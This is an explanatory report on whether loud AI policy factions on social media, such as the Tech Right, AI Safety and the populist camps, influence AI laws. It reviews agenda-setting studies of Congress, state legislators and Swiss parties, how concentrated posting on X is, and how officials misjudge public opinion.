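# Online AI Factions and Policy: Whether Loud Camps on Social Media Shape Laws and Regulations

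## The question, the AI factions and the steps from a post to a law

AI factions are loose camps of people who share a view of what governments should do about artificial intelligence. They argue on X, Reddit and specialist forums, and in podcasts and newsletters, while the body of AI law has grown quickly since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Journalists, investors and forecasters often treat the volume of the argument as a sign of which rules are coming.

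California's 2024 AI bills give reason to doubt that public attention helps a bill become law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, from the legislative tracker MultiState, described it as the year's most high-profile AI bill. More than 125 entertainment figures had signed a letter supporting it, and an industry group had released an AI-generated rock song against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That same month Newsom signed 18 other AI bills by MultiState's count, or 17 by his own count as reported by the European Audiovisual Observatory. They covered subjects such as deepfakes, training-data disclosure and health insurers'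 use of algorithms, and most passed with little public argument.

One bill proves very little. Newsom also vetoed bills that drew little attention, and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that he vetoed several without comment, including one on collision data from self-driving cars. He vetoed 18% of the bills that reached him that session, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*, so any bill had a good chance of being signed whether or not people were posting about it.

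Online salience is how much attention an issue or a camp gets on social media, measured in posts, accounts, views or shares. These measures can differ, because a few hundred people who post all day produce many posts from few accounts. The political agenda is the set of problems that officials are paying serious attention to, and agenda setting is the process by which problems get onto it. A policy outcome is a binding result (a law enacted, vetoed or repealed, an order signed, a rule issued) together with its text.

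### Six camps and their labels

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), updated three days after the November midterm elections, is the most detailed recent guide to the camps and sorts the people arguing about AI policy into six groups. Kate Gage is an interested party, as leader of the Higher Ground Institute, which exists to help progressive organizations adopt new technology. Its founder, Higher Ground Labs, announced at the launch that the institute would "help propel Democratic groups and the progressive movement forward". The guide's progressive leaning shows in its separate section on AI Populists. The table takes the six names and most of the aims from Gage. Many of the venues come from Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for new AI journalists. Justen's employer receives money from a major funder of AI safety work.

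| Faction | What it wants from government | Where it argues |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Few rules, and one federal law that overrides state AI laws | X, the *All-In* podcast, venture capital firms, the White House |
| AI Safety | Binding rules now for companies building the most capable models | LessWrong and other forums, X, open letters |
| AI Ethics | Action on harms that already exist, such as bias and discrimination | Academic conferences, Bluesky, research institutes |
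| AI Populists | Curbs on the wealth and power of AI companies | Unions, progressive groups, campaigns against data centers |
| MAGA Populists | Limits on Big Tech, protection for jobs and children | Steve Bannon's podcast, conservative media, local data center fights |
| Pragmatists | Influence over the wording of bills | Legislative drafting, rarely campaigns |

The Tech Right took much of its creed from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an internet movement that formed on X in late 2022 around a then-anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos. The account's owner argued that humanity should follow the "will of the universe" toward ever greater intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a more worldly version, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, he condemned people who fear the pace of AI, including those concerned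 with "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". Fewer people use the e/acc label now than at its peak in 2024, by Justen's account, but the Tech Right absorbed the movement's outlook, expecting abundance from AI and believing that regulation protects incumbents and helps China. David Sacks, an *All-In* host, brought these views to the White House as President Trump's AI adviser, a post he has since left.

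AI Safety advocates agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic but disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog grew into the forum LessWrong, wants development shut down. Others, around the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, see the AI company Anthropic as a cautious developer that may prevent a catastrophe, while Yudkowsky's side tends to see it as hypocritical. The two groups attack each other online, but an outsider counting "safety" posts would treat them as one faction.

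Their older quarrel is with the AI Ethics camp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that safety researchers treat AI as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Ethics researchers object that talk of extinction draws talent, money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, and safety researchers doubt that the ethics camp's recommendations are tractable. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two sides arguing on X, at conferences, in preprints and through public wagers.

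The two populist camps care less about what AI is. Gage's September edition of *The AI Factions* defines AI Populists by their question, "who has power?", and names a moratorium on data centers as their main lever, though some in the camp think it is the wrong fight. On the right, MAGA Populists distrust the same companies for partly different reasons, including religion, family and the replacement of American workers. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said the interests of Trump's main AI adviser were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Gage credits the Pragmatists with shaping bill text, not campaigns, so a measure of online loudness would barely detect them.

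All six names are labels that a writer chose, and people and groups can fit more than one. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as an ally of the Tech Right, but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* quotes an adviser to the group as a voice of the skeptics. That article divides conservatives into skeptics, techno-optimists and a large uncommitted middle. OpenAI's president funds the Tech Right's election network, while an OpenAI employee is the largest donor to a populist committee on the other side. The AI Now Institute has its roots in the ethics camp, but its *A Roadmap for Action* urges campaigners to make AI a fight about power, which is the populist position. The meaning of "safety" also varies. Gage notes that it can mean preventing extinction, discrimination or harm to children, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture.

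Two earlier classifications had only three camps each, and neither included populists. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) distinguished people worried about far-future risks, people alarmed by present harms, and people driven by revenue or national security. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) distinguished existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, and used one manifesto-style text to represent each camp.

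They are also missing from a map built from the posts themselves. *AI discourse analyzed*, an exploratory project on the Effective Altruism Forum, started with about 50 hand-picked X accounts, followed their connections outward, and used an AI model to summarize and group the views of some 740 accounts from 400,000 tweets. It found five clusters: a pragmatic safety establishment, people who expect doom, people racing to scale up models, open-source advocates, and skeptics who doubt that current methods lead to general intelligence. The choice of starting accounts shaped that result, and the researcher removed individuals with more than 300,000 followers. Even so, the map suggests that AI talk on X is not the whole argument, because the camps that worry about electricity bills and jobs mostly argue elsewhere.

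Some online anger has no legislative aim. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) covers 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 communities between November 2022 and June 2026. In the 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, against 4.4% in general AI forums. Opponents there also discuss direct action, such as using tools that trap the crawlers AI companies use to collect text. A forecaster who counted all of this as pressure for a law would overestimate that pressure.

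### From a post to a binding rule

A post can lead to an enforced rule in six steps. First, people post about a subject. Second, officials or their staff notice and begin to treat it as a problem worth their time. Third, somebody drafts a proposal. Fourth, the proposal gets past each veto point, a stage at which one person or body can stop it. Fifth, negotiators settle the final text, which may keep little of the first draft. Sixth, an agency, a prosecutor or a court enforces the rule, though enforcement may fail.

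Proposals can fail on the way from a post to a law in ways that a count of posts would miss. In Connecticut in 2024, a broad AI bill passed the state Senate but stalled in the House because Governor Ned Lamont did not support it. In California, a federal judge suspended a new law on deceptive political deepfakes within weeks of Newsom signing it. MultiState reported both cases.

The gatekeepers vary with the kind of rule:

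- A US state bill becomes law when the legislature passes it and the governor signs it or lets it stand unsigned; in California a two-thirds vote of both chambers can override a veto, but rarely does.
- An EU regulation begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, and binds every member state once the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, agree on a single text.
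- An executive order takes effect on the president's signature, without a vote in Congress, and directs federal agencies under powers that the Constitution or existing statutes already provide.
- An agency rule starts from a statute that gives the agency authority; the agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments from the public, and issues a final version that courts can review.

An executive order needs only one person's decision at the start. This favors people with access, meaning direct contact with those who draft or sign a policy, which post counts don't measure.

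Officials can also take up a subject without any influence from social media. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 US states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports focused more on benefits than risks, a much more positive outlook than Reddit's. Over roughly the same period, the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024.

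### Why noise and policy can rise together

If posts about an AI issue and laws about it increase in the same year, the posts may have caused the laws because legislators saw the anger and acted on it. Most people favor this explanation.

The policy fight may equally have caused the posts. In 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation into the federal budget bill, so quietly that opposition only picked up after the House had passed it, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. The uproar then drew in left-wing senators, union leaders and Steve Bannon. The proposal came before most of the uproar, though the uproar may have affected it afterwards.

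An outside event may also have caused both the posts and the law. ChatGPT's release set millions of people talking about AI and gave legislators a reason to write bills. News coverage can do the same on a small scale, and an experiment supports the part of that claim about posts. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White arranged for small groups of news outlets to publish on a chosen policy subject in randomly selected weeks. Coverage by three outlets raised discussion of a subject across social media by more than 62%, the Harvard Gazette reported. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) measures the rise against a day's normal volume and puts it at 13,166 extra posts over the week. A legislator who reads the same articles may act without seeing a post. Such experiments are rare because researchers usually cannot randomize the news, outlets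 follow their readers' interests, and one story can reach everybody at once, as King (2019) explained in a talk also titled *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*.

Without an experiment, researchers rely on timing. A lead-lag analysis tests whether attention in one group regularly comes before attention in another. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to tweets by US legislators and members of the public, because earlier work had shown that the two groups care about similar issues but not which group moves first. Timing can help tell the first story from the second, but it is much less useful for ruling out a common cause. If a new model comes out on Monday and X reacts that evening and a Senate office a week later, the posts come first even though they did not cause the office's reaction.

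Influencing whether officials discuss a problem is different from influencing what they decide. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and he agreed with its author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He still vetoed it that September, because it picked out models by their cost and scale rather than by the risks of their use. The bill's supporters had clearly helped put the problem on the agenda, but the bill did not become law. Weeks earlier, Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of a bill like this one can depend on how persuasive "the last person on the call" was.

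A small camp can therefore have influence if it has access to officials. The American Conservative judges the techno-optimists to be the smallest group on the right and attributes their enormous influence partly to their presence at the highest levels of government. Humans First, by contrast, claims to speak for the MAGA base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration as saying that nobody in the group had "any access, visibility, or influence" in the White House. The source was anonymous and may have wanted to play the group down, but a large following would not prove the source wrong.

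## Do politicians follow social media? The evidence on agenda setting

Political scientists know more about whether social media posts lead officials to notice and discuss a subject than about any later step toward a law. Most of their evidence comes from Twitter (now X), because politicians, news outlets and ordinary users post there in the same format and every post is timestamped. Studies of the United States fairly consistently find that members of Congress tend to take up a subject after their own party's supporters do, that they respond somewhat less to other people, and that news coverage influences all of these groups. Few studies examine whether any of this changes a law.

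### How a lead-lag test works

A lead-lag test needs a daily figure for each group: the share of its posts that day that concern one subject. Call the legislators' share L and the public's share P, and suppose for simplicity that only the previous day matters. The researcher then fits two equations:

L(today) = a₁ + b₁ × L(yesterday) + c₁ × P(yesterday) + error

P(today) = a₂ + b₂ × P(yesterday) + c₂ × L(yesterday) + error

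The *a* terms are constants. The *b* terms capture persistence, since people who posted about something yesterday often carry on today. The *c* terms matter most. c₁ measures how much the public's attention yesterday helps to predict legislators' attention today, after accounting for what legislators were already discussing. If c₁ is large and c₂ is close to zero, the public leads. Statisticians call the pair of equations a vector autoregression, or VAR.

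Suppose the estimates are b₁ = 0.5, c₁ = 0.2, b₂ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.05, and both constants are zero. Nobody discusses the subject until Monday, when it takes up 10% of the public's posts.

| Day | Public's attention (%) | Legislators' attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Thursday | 0.77 | 1.24 |

Wednesday's figure for legislators is 0.5 × 2 plus 0.2 × 4. From Tuesday to Thursday, the legislators' extra attention adds up to about 5 percentage points. If the jump had begun among legislators, the same calculation would give the public only about 1.3 extra points over three days. In this invented case, the public's effect on legislators is about four times as large as the legislators' effect on the public. Researchers call the running total a cumulative impulse response. Most of the results below take that form, giving the predicted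 rise in one group's attention, in points, over the week or two after another group's attention rises by ten points.

The test can still mislead when one event draws both groups' attention, as when a new AI model gets attention on X first and in a Senate office later. Suppose no legislator ever reads a post, the public gives each release ten points of attention the same day, and legislators' offices give it two points the next day. Legislators' attention is then always a fifth of the public's on the previous day, so the regression gives a c₁ of 0.2, the same as in the example above. Adding news coverage as a third group helps if the shared cause appears in the news, but it doesn't control for unmeasured causes.

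The political calendar creates a similar problem. If party leaders schedule a vote for Wednesday, supporters may post about it on Tuesday and legislators on Wednesday. The supporters' posts come first in the data, even though legislators put the subject on the agenda.

### Whom members of Congress follow

Barberá and colleagues collected the 651,116 tweets, excluding retweets, that members of the 113th Congress sent in 2013 and 2014. They identified what the tweets were about with a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. They pooled each day's tweets by party and chamber, set the model to find 100 topics, and dropped those with no political content, such as Valentine's Day. They then merged near-duplicates, which arose for the 2013 government shutdown because Democrats and Republicans used different words for it. This left 46 political issues, including gun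 violence, student debt and the Affordable Care Act, but none about AI.

They then measured how much attention four samples of the public gave to the same issues. The samples reflect different theories about whether politicians respond to everyone, people who follow the news, or their party's base. The model used data from the previous seven days instead of just the previous day, and included 36 large media outlets as another group. The table shows the approximate response over the 15 days after a group's attention to an issue rises by ten points for a single day.

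| Group whose attention jumps | Who is in the sample | Democrats in Congress add | Republicans in Congress add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's supporters | 10,000 users who follow at least three of the party's members and none of the other party's | 3 points | 3 points |
| Other party's supporters | 10,000 users chosen by the same rule | 2.5 points | 2 points |
| Attentive public | 10,000 users who follow at least one of five major news outlets | 2.25 points | 1.75 points |
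| General public | 25,000 US users picked at random | 2 points | 1.5 points |

The responses are larger if the rise in attention lasts. Democrats in Congress respond by about 7 points to a lasting rise among their own supporters and by 4.5 points to one among the general public.

Members of Congress also influenced party supporters, but more weakly. When attention to an issue rose by ten points among Democrats or Republicans in Congress, it rose by only 0.75 or 1.25 points, respectively, among Republican supporters. However, members of Congress talk about politics far more than the public does, so their attention jumps by that much more often. Separate estimates for each issue showed that members followed their supporters most on issues the supporters cared about a great deal, such as gun violence for Democrats and the 2013 IRS scandal for Republicans.

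These effects look small in absolute terms. The sampled Democratic supporters together sent about 18,000 tweets a day, so a ten-point jump is roughly 1,800 extra tweets. Democrats in Congress sent about 420 a day, so a three-point response is about a dozen extra tweets spread over two weeks. Barberá and colleagues consider responses of this size meaningful because it is hard to get any issue onto a crowded agenda, and a little more attention at the right moment can be enough.

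The table also shows a narrower gap between the groups than the article's summary suggests. The article reports little evidence that Congress follows the general public, yet when the general public's attention to an issue rises, the effect on Democrats is two-thirds that of an equal rise among the party's supporters. The groups differ mostly in how often their attention shifts. Random Twitter users pay so little attention to politics that their attention to an issue almost never jumps by ten points.

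The authors describe their analysis as descriptive, since something they did not observe may have influenced both legislators and the public. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the findings show "definitively" that members are more likely to follow than to lead. The algorithm also learned its topics from legislators' tweets, so it could not find an issue that the public cared about and Congress ignored. This would make Congress look more responsive than it was. The authors reran the analysis with topics drawn from everybody's tweets and reached similar conclusions, which partly addresses this problem.

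Politicians probably track some AI factions more closely than others. Many MAGA Populists probably follow several Republican politicians and no Democrats, which would place them in the group that Republican members track most closely. Someone in the AI Safety camp who mostly follows researchers, or politicians of both parties, would fall into a group with less influence. This is an inference from tweets more than a decade old, and it doesn't show whether either camp represents many voters.

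Congress has also changed since then. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), which covers about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 newsletters by members between 2009 and 2022, finds that their rhetoric has become more partisan. This would be consistent with members following their own supporters more closely than before, although the working paper measures what members write, not whom they follow. Members also post much more. For *2025 Congress on X* (2025), the public affairs software company Quorum counted 618,545 posts by members in 2025, nearly as many as Barberá and colleagues collected for two years. One representative, out of 535 members of Congress, posted 57 times a day, or about 3% of the total. Anyone counting congressional posts about AI would need to check how many come from a few people.

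### Newspapers, parties and a Swiss exception

Work on Switzerland gives less support to the idea that any one group leads. In *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* (2021), Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues applied the same model to 2.78 million articles from 84 newspapers, about 6,500 tweets from party accounts and 210,000 tweets from politicians, all from 2018 and 2019. Software trained on labelled examples sorted the texts by issue, and the analysis covered the environment, gender equality, Europe and immigration. The study had no sample of the public, so it tests whether politicians and parties lead or follow the press, not whether politicians follow voters.

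Overall, parties, newspapers and individual politicians each followed the others about as much as they led them. The exception was the environment, where newspapers responded to party tweets more than parties responded to newspapers, by a little over two percentage points. The researchers had expected parties to lead both newspapers and their own politicians, and newspapers to lead individual politicians.

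The effect is so large that it more likely reflects parties and newspapers both responding to outside events than parties using Twitter to steer the press. The party accounts together posted about nine tweets a day, so a ten-point jump on one day amounts to roughly one extra tweet. By Gilardi and colleagues' own conversion, that jump goes with some 800 additional newspaper articles on the environment in an average week, which one tweet can hardly have produced. Large climate strikes took place in Switzerland throughout 2019, and if parties tweeted about a strike on the day while newspapers covered it for several days afterwards, the parties would appear to lead. Gilardi and colleagues also point to the strikes, but they think the strikes made the press more receptive to what parties posted. Their model controls for parties' press releases but includes no measure of the strikes.

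The exception is also unstable. In *Issue Ownership and Agenda Setting in the 2019 Swiss National Elections*, the same team (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) looked again at January to October 2019, using 37,225 newspaper articles and counting party press releases alongside tweets. They found that parties led the media only on gender, the issue that received the least attention in the campaign, and not on the environment, which dominated it. The exception moved from one issue to another when the study used a shorter period and a broader measure of what parties were saying. The paper concludes that outside events may largely set the agenda during a campaign, for parties and media alike.

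### Attention to a problem and attention to a remedy

*Social Media and Policy Responses to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Switzerland* (Gilardi, Gessler and colleagues, 2021) makes a more useful distinction between attention to a problem, the virus, and attention to two proposed solutions, face masks and a contact-tracing app. The researchers collected 612,177 tweets and 441,458 newspaper articles from late February to mid-August 2020. More than half a million of the tweets came from 19,487 users who followed at least five Swiss news outlets, a group they call the attentive public.

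No group consistently led discussion of the virus itself, though politicians responded somewhat to the attentive public. In mid-March more than half of all newspaper articles mentioned the pandemic, and the researchers conclude that everyone was reacting to the same emergency.

By contrast, politicians and newspapers tweeted more about masks after the attentive public did. Newspapers also prompted tweets from the public, but less strongly. Politicians' tweets came before those of party accounts and before newspaper articles. There was hardly any pattern for the app, perhaps because it was voluntary and interested mainly people who cared about the technology or privacy, whereas mask rules applied to everyone and divided people.

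Switzerland made masks compulsory on public transport on July 6, 2020, after politicians had been tweeting about them for a long time. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that the politicians and the attentive public prepared the ground for the rule. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the study does not test it. The executive dominated decisions on these measures and excluded members of parliament for several weeks, so most of the politicians whose tweets led the debate were not making the decisions. The government might have issued the same rule in the same week based on infection figures alone.

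If AI resembles this case, posts about AI in general would be of little use to a forecaster, because all the camps react to the same model releases and news. Posts about a particular remedy, such as a moratorium on data centers, would be more useful, especially where the remedy is compulsory and contested. One mask rule in one small country is weak evidence for this, and even there the responses were small, at most about two points.

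### State legislators respond to Congress and to their own voters

US states have passed many more AI laws than Congress, so state legislators are more relevant to much of American AI policy. Andreu Casas, Oscar Stuhler and colleagues studied these legislators in *Bottom Up?* (*Journal of Politics*, 2026). They collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state and federal politicians, news outlets and members of the public, trained software to label each tweet by issue, and tested which group's attention to an issue changed first.

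State legislators consistently followed the issues that members of Congress were discussing. There was also strong evidence that they followed the public in their own states, and more moderate evidence that they followed regional news outlets. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary from CSMaP, the New York University center behind the study, adds that legislators responded most strongly to partisans who follow state politics closely. It reports no substantial effect from Presidents Trump or Biden, or from national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

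The weak influence of presidents and national media is surprising, given how much people complain that state politics has become national. National debate may reach state legislators mostly through members of Congress. If so, a national argument about AI on X or a podcast would matter less to them than the same argument from a member of Congress or from active party supporters in the state. The study did not test AI, as its data end a year before ChatGPT's release.

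### News coverage causes some of the posting

All of the studies so far infer influence from timing. The experiment by King, Schneer and White gives stronger evidence of causation, but it tests what makes people post and does not measure what politicians do.

The researchers recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, a group of two to five outlets agreed on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion, and each outlet prepared an article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, randomly chose one for publication and used the other as the comparison. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Because they chose the week at random, a new bill or a viral post could not explain why people posted more when the articles ran.

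*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* reports that posts across the whole policy area, not only on the articles' subject, rose by 19.4% on the first day, or about 4,400 posts. The effect faded to roughly nothing by the sixth day. The headline rise of more than 62% is measured against a single day's posts and equals 10.4% of the whole week's posts. Nearly 3,300 more people posted on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same users posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way, as did users with many followers and users with few.

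These findings give two reasons for caution in treating online attention as a political signal. A surge may start in newsrooms, so a forecaster who counts news coverage and posts as separate evidence is partly double-counting. Surges can also be very short, and an effect that lasts five days ends long before a legislative committee can hold a hearing, let alone before a bill passes. However, the researchers mostly chose quiet weeks, and the articles came from small outlets. In their non-randomized analysis of a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day.

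A later paper by King and other colleagues suggests that getting people to post is easier than changing what they think. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with one major outlet to test effects on citizens' knowledge and views and, as the title indicates, found limited influence. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiment, which measured different things with different outlets.

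Journalists also pick up what people post. Gilardi and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists rated tweets about as newsworthy as Associated Press headlines. In the American data of Barberá and colleagues, media outlets followed the attention of party supporters more closely than that of the general public, and changes in media attention then predicted changes in what Congress discussed. Together, these findings suggest a loop in which engaged partisans post, journalists write stories about the posts, politicians respond to the stories, and the stories prompt more posts. A small online camp that journalists follow could influence politicians this way even if no politician ever looked at its posts.

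### The gap between attention and law

The lead-lag studies above measure whether politicians post about a subject, and none uses a bill, a vote or an enacted text as its outcome. Barberá and colleagues acknowledge this and call issue attention a first step, reasoning that legislators cannot act on a problem they ignore. But most subjects that get attention never lead to a law.

Posting is also one of the easiest things a politician can do. Gilardi and colleagues place party tweets and parliamentary questions in the "symbolic" agenda, as opposed to the "substantial" agenda of actual decisions. They expected the media to influence the symbolic agenda more easily. If they are right, the three-point effect on tweets is probably an upper limit on the effect of the same pressure on lawmaking, though no one has measured the two side by side in these data.

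The closest test of whether social media activity has political consequences uses politicians' own posts. Jeremy Gelman and Steven Wilson classified millions of social media posts by members of Congress as partisan or not, to measure how much effort each member put into partisan fights. According to the Social Science Research Council, their book *Posting for Power* shows that members engage in these fights to win reelection and promotion, and that the fights have no substantial legislative or electoral consequences. This is evidence against assuming that Congress is about to legislate when its members post a lot of partisan content. It does not settle whether public pressure online changes laws, because a member may respond to supporters with a partisan post, a bill, or both.

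Other studies examine only part of the path from social media to policy. *All the Tweets Fit to Print*, a preprint from August 2026, pairs about 1.5 million congressional tweets with 1.4 million news articles to test whether tweeting gets members more local coverage, so it again measures attention rather than policy. *Top-Down Federalism*, by McCann, Shipan and Volden, does measure state policy, but it tests whether Congress can change that policy merely by discussing an issue, without passing a law. It does not examine public posting.

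The gap has practical causes. Congress produces hundreds of tweets a day, which is plenty of data for a statistical model. Very few bills become law, and the process takes months or years, during which many other things happen. A researcher tracing the effect of an online surge on the text of enacted laws would have only a handful of cases, each with many rival explanations. Close study of individual bills may be the best available method, even though one case can never show what would have happened without the posts.

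The evidence is even thinner for AI. Nearly all the Twitter data in these studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the newest data, from the August preprint, end in July 2023. The large public argument about AI has happened almost entirely since then, on a platform with new owners and a different mix of users.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) measures legislators' attention to AI in 33 parliaments. It finds that speeches touching on AI rose from 1.06% of all substantive speech in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. The share of that debate concerned with work, including jobs, skills and control in the workplace, rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these figures imply that about one speech in 175 in 2026 was about AI and work, three times the share in 2023. Taiwan and Singapore gave the subject the most attention. The study has no matching data on social media, so it cannot show whether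 the speeches followed a rise in posts, news coverage or changes in the labor market.

Even so, the figures are a useful check on how prominent AI may seem in a policy enthusiast's feed. In 2026, more than 98% of parliamentary speech was about something else. This does not mean that few AI laws were coming, since most of the AI bills that Newsom signed in 2024 also passed with little public argument.

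How often politicians discuss an issue also doesn't show which policies they favor. *Meeting the Coming Wave* finds that party families differ much less in how often they discuss AI and work than in how they define the problem. In the United States, a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS tried to record every member of Congress's position on AI, and described the results as strikingly partisan in *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Republicans mostly favored light regulation, although some, such as Senator Josh Hawley, were forceful critics of AI.

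A partisan split would be expected whether members follow their own supporters or their party's leader. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, told NOTUS that President Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had "really set things back in Congress". On that account, Republican members took their position on AI from the White House, and counting their supporters' posts would not have revealed the reason.

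## Who is loud online, and whom they represent

Members of Congress follow their own party's active supporters more closely than they follow the public. Those supporters are a small part of the electorate, and an even smaller group writes most of the political posts on X. Surveys suggest that the public's concerns about AI differ from those of the loudest camps, so these posts may be a poor guide to public opinion on the subject.

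### How a few people can fill a feed

Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* analyzed three months of tweets from 2021 by 917 adults who had volunteered their account names and whose accounts were public. The most active quarter produced 97% of the tweets, counting retweets and replies. The median user in that quarter tweeted 65 times a month, and the median user among the rest did not tweet at all. About half of the heavy users' tweets were retweets and only 14% were original posts, so much of the volume was people passing on the same messages. Political posting is even more concentrated. Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?* cites an estimate by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and colleagues that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets.

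Heavy posting doesn't guarantee an audience. In Pew's data, a typical heavy user's posts together drew about 37 likes and one retweet a month. For this reason, it matters a great deal whether a forecaster counts posts, accounts or views. Here is an invented example of three groups on one day:

| Group | Accounts | Posts | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people who each post 40 times | 50 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
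| 1,000 people who each post once | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| One person whose post goes viral | 1 | 1 | 5,000,000 |

Each group is the largest by one measure. Views seem to be the best estimate of reach, but X can count the same person more than once, and many viewers disagree with what they see.

Attention can be very concentrated even when thousands of people take part. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 tweets from 8,148 accounts in one week of March 2026. The top 1% of accounts (81) received 61.5% of all engagement, and the top 10% received 96.2%. The exact shares may differ in debates about AI.

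The mix of people who post on X has also changed. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two large national election surveys to estimate how posters had voted. In 2020, the share of posts from Democratic voters was about 45 percentage points higher than the share from Republican voters. By 2024 Republicans had a small lead, although slightly more of X's users were still Democrats. Many Democrats kept visiting but posted far less. In both years, the people who posted most about politics were those with the strongest preference for their own party over the other. The estimates are rough because they rely on people's reports of their own habits. Still, a swing of about 50 points means that posts against AI regulation could have multiplied on X between 2020 and 2024 without anyone changing their mind.

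X's ranking algorithm then determines which of these posts people see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the For You feed with the chronological Following feed. The For You feed contained 14.2% more political content, which would raise its share from 38% of posts to about 43%. It also contained more right-leaning content, regardless of the user's politics, but not significantly more left-leaning content. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, which found that X's ranking favors emotionally charged and toxic posts, as well as divisive posts that users say they don't want.

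Likes and retweets have a similar bias. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* examined 6,135 tweets by US senators and found that those dismissing opponents got more likes and retweets than those engaging with them constructively. If anything, the 856 people surveyed from the broader public preferred the constructive tweets.

It has been harder for researchers to check who is loud online and whom they represent since 2023, when Twitter ended free access to its data for academics. WIRED reported at the time that the cheapest enterprise package would cost $42,000 a month. Tracking 25,000 random users, as Barberá and colleagues did, would be much harder today. Researchers now rely more on surveys, test accounts and keyword searches, which find posts that match chosen terms but cannot show what share of all posts they make up. Even a study of known accounts can have gaps.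 *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) has an incomplete set of posts for 23 of its 505 accounts because of data limits.

X has published its ranking code, and its owner Elon Musk said in March 2023 that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records his later statements that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that a lightweight version of the AI model Grok would replace it. If X did both, the published code would quickly go out of date and would reveal little about how Grok scores a given post.

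### What officials and journalists conclude

People who see many posts from a small group tend to think the group is large. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) found this in three studies with 1,090 participants. On Reddit, toxic posters are 3% of users and write about a third of the content. According to ScienceBlog, participants guessed that these users wrote 38% of the content, which is close, but also that they made up 38% of accounts.

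Politicians may make the same mistake. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a paper by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, argues that the most outspoken users could distort the positions that legislators take, according to a summary by Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it on legislators.

Direct evidence shows that politicians misjudge public opinion, although it doesn't single out social media as the reason. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 US state politicians in 2012 and 2014 how many of their constituents supported various policies, and compared the answers with survey estimates. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so more. Broockman and Skovron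 suspect this happened because Republican citizens had become especially likely to contact legislators.

Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that unelected insiders, such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, were about as inaccurate as politicians, but their errors did not lean in one ideological direction. These insiders tended to assume that the public agreed with them.

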